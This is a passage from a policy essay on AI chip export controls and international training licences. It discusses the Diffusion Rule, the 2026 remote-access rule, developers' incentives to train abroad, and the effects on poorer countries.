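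The rule could also have encouraged developers to publish their models' weights. It restricted exports of the most advanced models' weights, but only if the developer kept them private. A company that trained such a model abroad could escape the restriction by publishing the weights. Anyone could then copy them, including the hostile states that the rule was meant to keep from obtaining dangerous models.

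The rule also had supporters, including Anthropic, which saw it as a way to keep powerful AI infrastructure from China and preserve America's lead. The company itself would benefit from that lead. CNAS (2025), another Washington think tank, wanted to make small quantities of chips easy to export but keep something like the caps for countries that might overtake the United States, naming the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia.

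On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule* (Swanson, 2025) reports that the administration's reasons included the burden on industry and the resentment of countries given "second-tier" status. Formal repeal took much longer, and in May 2026 GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) found that the unenforced rule was still legally in effect.

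The government also considered a replacement that sorted projects by size. Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* describes a draft that would have given quick approval to orders of up to 1,000 GB300 chips. Owners of medium-sized projects would have had to accept inspections, and any organisation that wanted 200,000 or more chips in one country would have had to invest in American AI infrastructure. The Commerce Department withdrew the draft in March 2026.

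The rule that replaced the Diffusion Rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it provides more than 12 million TPP (about 760 H100s) to companies with headquarters in China or another restricted country. Exports to five Article 5 parties (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil) also need a licence, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States.

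The main test has therefore changed from where the chips are to who uses them. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), renting out computing power did not count as an export under earlier guidance. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that Chinese companies that could not buy the chips had been renting them abroad, including in South-East Asia.

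This is good evidence that AI companies will use computing power in another country when a rule stops them from having it at home. But avoiding such rules explains only part of Malaysia's boom. CSIS expected ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, to lease 628 megawatts there by 2027, about 18 per cent of the projected total. Even counting other Chinese tenants, much of the growth probably came from cheap power, available land and ordinary demand, so the causes are mixed, as they were for refrigerants.

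### When moving pays

Take an invented developer whose home state requires a safety licence for any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP. It plans a run of 2 × 10²⁶ and can rent 50,000 chips in an exempt state, where the run would take about 116 days. Each chip, with its share of cooling, draws 1.4 kilowatts, and electricity there is 3 cents per kilowatt-hour cheaper. Suppose that reporting duties at home cost a million dollars, and that waiting for the licence would delay the model by three months, at a loss of 50 million dollars a month:

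chip-hours = 50,000 × 24 × 116 = 139 million

saving on electricity = 139 million × 1.4 × 0.03 = 5.8 million dollars

saving on reports = 1 million dollars

saving from avoiding the delay = 3 × 50 = 150 million dollars

Cheap electricity influences where AI developers locate more than reporting requirements do, and licensing requirements matter far more than either. An exemption from reporting would attract few developers that were not coming anyway, while an exemption from a licence or a ban could attract many. The most dangerous exemptions to grant therefore also give companies the strongest reason to move.

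Training is also easier to move than chemical production. The developer's engineers can stay in their home country, operate the chips remotely and copy the finished model back. Building a data centre can take more than a year, but a developer that finds one with spare capacity could start within weeks.

### What the duty follows

Whether this developer escapes the licence depends on what the agreement attaches it to.

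| The duty follows | Does the developer need a licence? | How it might avoid one |
|---|---|---|
| The territory where training takes place | No | It already has, by renting abroad |
| The developer's headquarters | Yes | Have an independent foreign company train the model |
| The chips | Yes, if the supplying country makes it a condition | Use chips from a country outside the agreement |
| The market where the model is sold | Yes, before selling it in a fully bound state | Keep the model for internal use or sell it elsewhere |

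A duty based on territory is the easiest to enforce, because the host government can enter the data centre and cut off the power. But it doesn't work in an exempt country, where the host government has no duty to enforce. If an agreement relies on territory alone, developers can train without a licence in any exempt country.

A duty based on where a company is headquartered can still cover an existing developer that opens a subsidiary in an exempt country. The United States already uses this test for exports of advanced chips. In May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed that subsidiaries of companies based in China and other restricted countries need a licence even when they operate elsewhere, according to *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026). The duty would not cover an independent company, and engineers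 could leave a developer to found one in the exempt country. Even for a subsidiary, the home government would need the host country's permission to inspect the data centre.

Attaching the duty to the chips also reaches those new companies, and a supplying country can define the duty broadly. The November rule, for example, covers a customer from an unrestricted country that trains models on a restricted company's behalf, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). If a data centre won't say who its customers are, the supplier must assume that the sale needs a licence. The rule can also apply to chips already abroad if their owner starts renting them to a restricted company, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains.

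An operator might try to stay below the 12 million TPP threshold by dividing its chips among several sites, so the rule counts data centres that share work over a network together. Sites that do not share work are counted separately, so a restricted company could perhaps rent 700 chips from each of ten unconnected operators. That would help it answer customers' questions, but it could not combine all 7,000 chips for one large training run.

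However, rules on chips give a lot of power to the few countries that supply them. A government might accept that a dangerous training run needs a licence and still object to the United States deciding who may rent computing power in Kuala Lumpur. The legal basis for controlling remote access is also uncertain. WilmerHale points out that BIS had asked Congress for a law on it, apparently because BIS thought it needed one. A treaty could give the rule a firmer basis if the supplying states agreed to use chip licences only to enforce the common safety duties. Chip controls would still become less effective as China made better chips.

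Market-access rules apply to any developer that wants to sell in countries with full obligations, wherever it trains its models. The EU's AI Act works mainly this way. Few commercial developers could give up both Europe and the United States, so the pressure to comply is strong. But a model is sold only after it is trained, and by then someone may already have stolen it or used it to do harm. The rules would not affect a state laboratory with no customers, and a developer that publishes its weights abroad might ignore them if it earns nothing from the weights.

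The licence requirement for dangerous training should depend on where the developer has its headquarters and where its chips come from, with checks at the point of sale as a backstop. The host country would still have to admit inspectors from the start. The parties could agree to accept each other's licences so that a developer doesn't have to apply to three governments. These rules would mainly miss a developer that starts in an exempt country, uses chips from outside the agreement and sells nothing in the bound states. Only a limit in the exempt country would cover it.

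### Whether poorer countries would lose investment

Governments in exempt countries may object that these measures would take away their chance to attract data centres. This is a good objection to location caps like those in the Diffusion Rule, which could have made Oracle cut its plans in Malaysia however safely it ran its data centres. It is a weaker objection to a safety licence that follows the developer. The developer would have the same duty in Malaysia as in Texas, so it could still choose Malaysia for its cheaper power, and the country would lose only the investment that depended on weaker rules.

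That loss could still matter to a country with little else to offer. A data centre can bring construction work, tax revenue and better power lines, though it employs few people once it is running. Exempt countries would also compete with richer ones for data centres. On 20 November 2026 President Trump threatened "a tremendous tax" on American companies that build AI data centres abroad, according to AP's *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries*. He gave no details and said he had not yet told his officials. If he went ahead, the tax could cost poorer countries far more investment than a safety licence would.

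A headquarters test can also treat local companies worse than foreign ones. Under the November rule, a Malaysian company needs a licence to import advanced chips into Malaysia, while an American company there can file monthly reports instead, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026). Companies from some of the poorest countries are treated even worse, because they face the same limit on rented computing power as Chinese companies. The restricted list in Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) includes Haiti, Afghanistan and the Central African Republic.

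An AI agreement could do the opposite and reserve its exemptions for locally controlled projects below a ceiling. A university that trained a model for local languages would have simple duties, while a foreign developer in the same building would have full ones. The Diffusion Rule's limit for small orders, about 1,700 H100s, gives an idea of the scale. At CSIS's prices that many would cost about 42 million dollars, and together they would need:

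10²⁴ FLOP: 17 days

10²⁵ FLOP: 170 days

10²⁶ FLOP: 4.7 years

This ceiling leaves a wide safety margin for now if the dangerous level is 10²⁶ operations, but it is much too high if the level is 10²⁴, as in the draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The ceiling would also need to be lowered regularly if the computation needed for a given capability fell threefold a year, because training that would occupy 1,700 H100s for 4.7 years today would take them about six months in two years' time. It should apply to all the chips a project holds, because the American limit reset every year and would have let one buyer collect 5,100 chips in three years.

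Defining local control is harder than counting chips, because a local company could own the data centre and rent nearly all of it to a foreign developer, or train a model under contract and send the weights abroad. The parties could adapt the American look-through rule and treat a project as foreign if a foreign developer used more than a small share of the computing power or had a right to the finished model. Ordinary foreign investors could still fund projects in return for a share of the profits. A poor country may have no other way to pay for its first large computer, so few could use the exemption if it excluded every project with foreign money.
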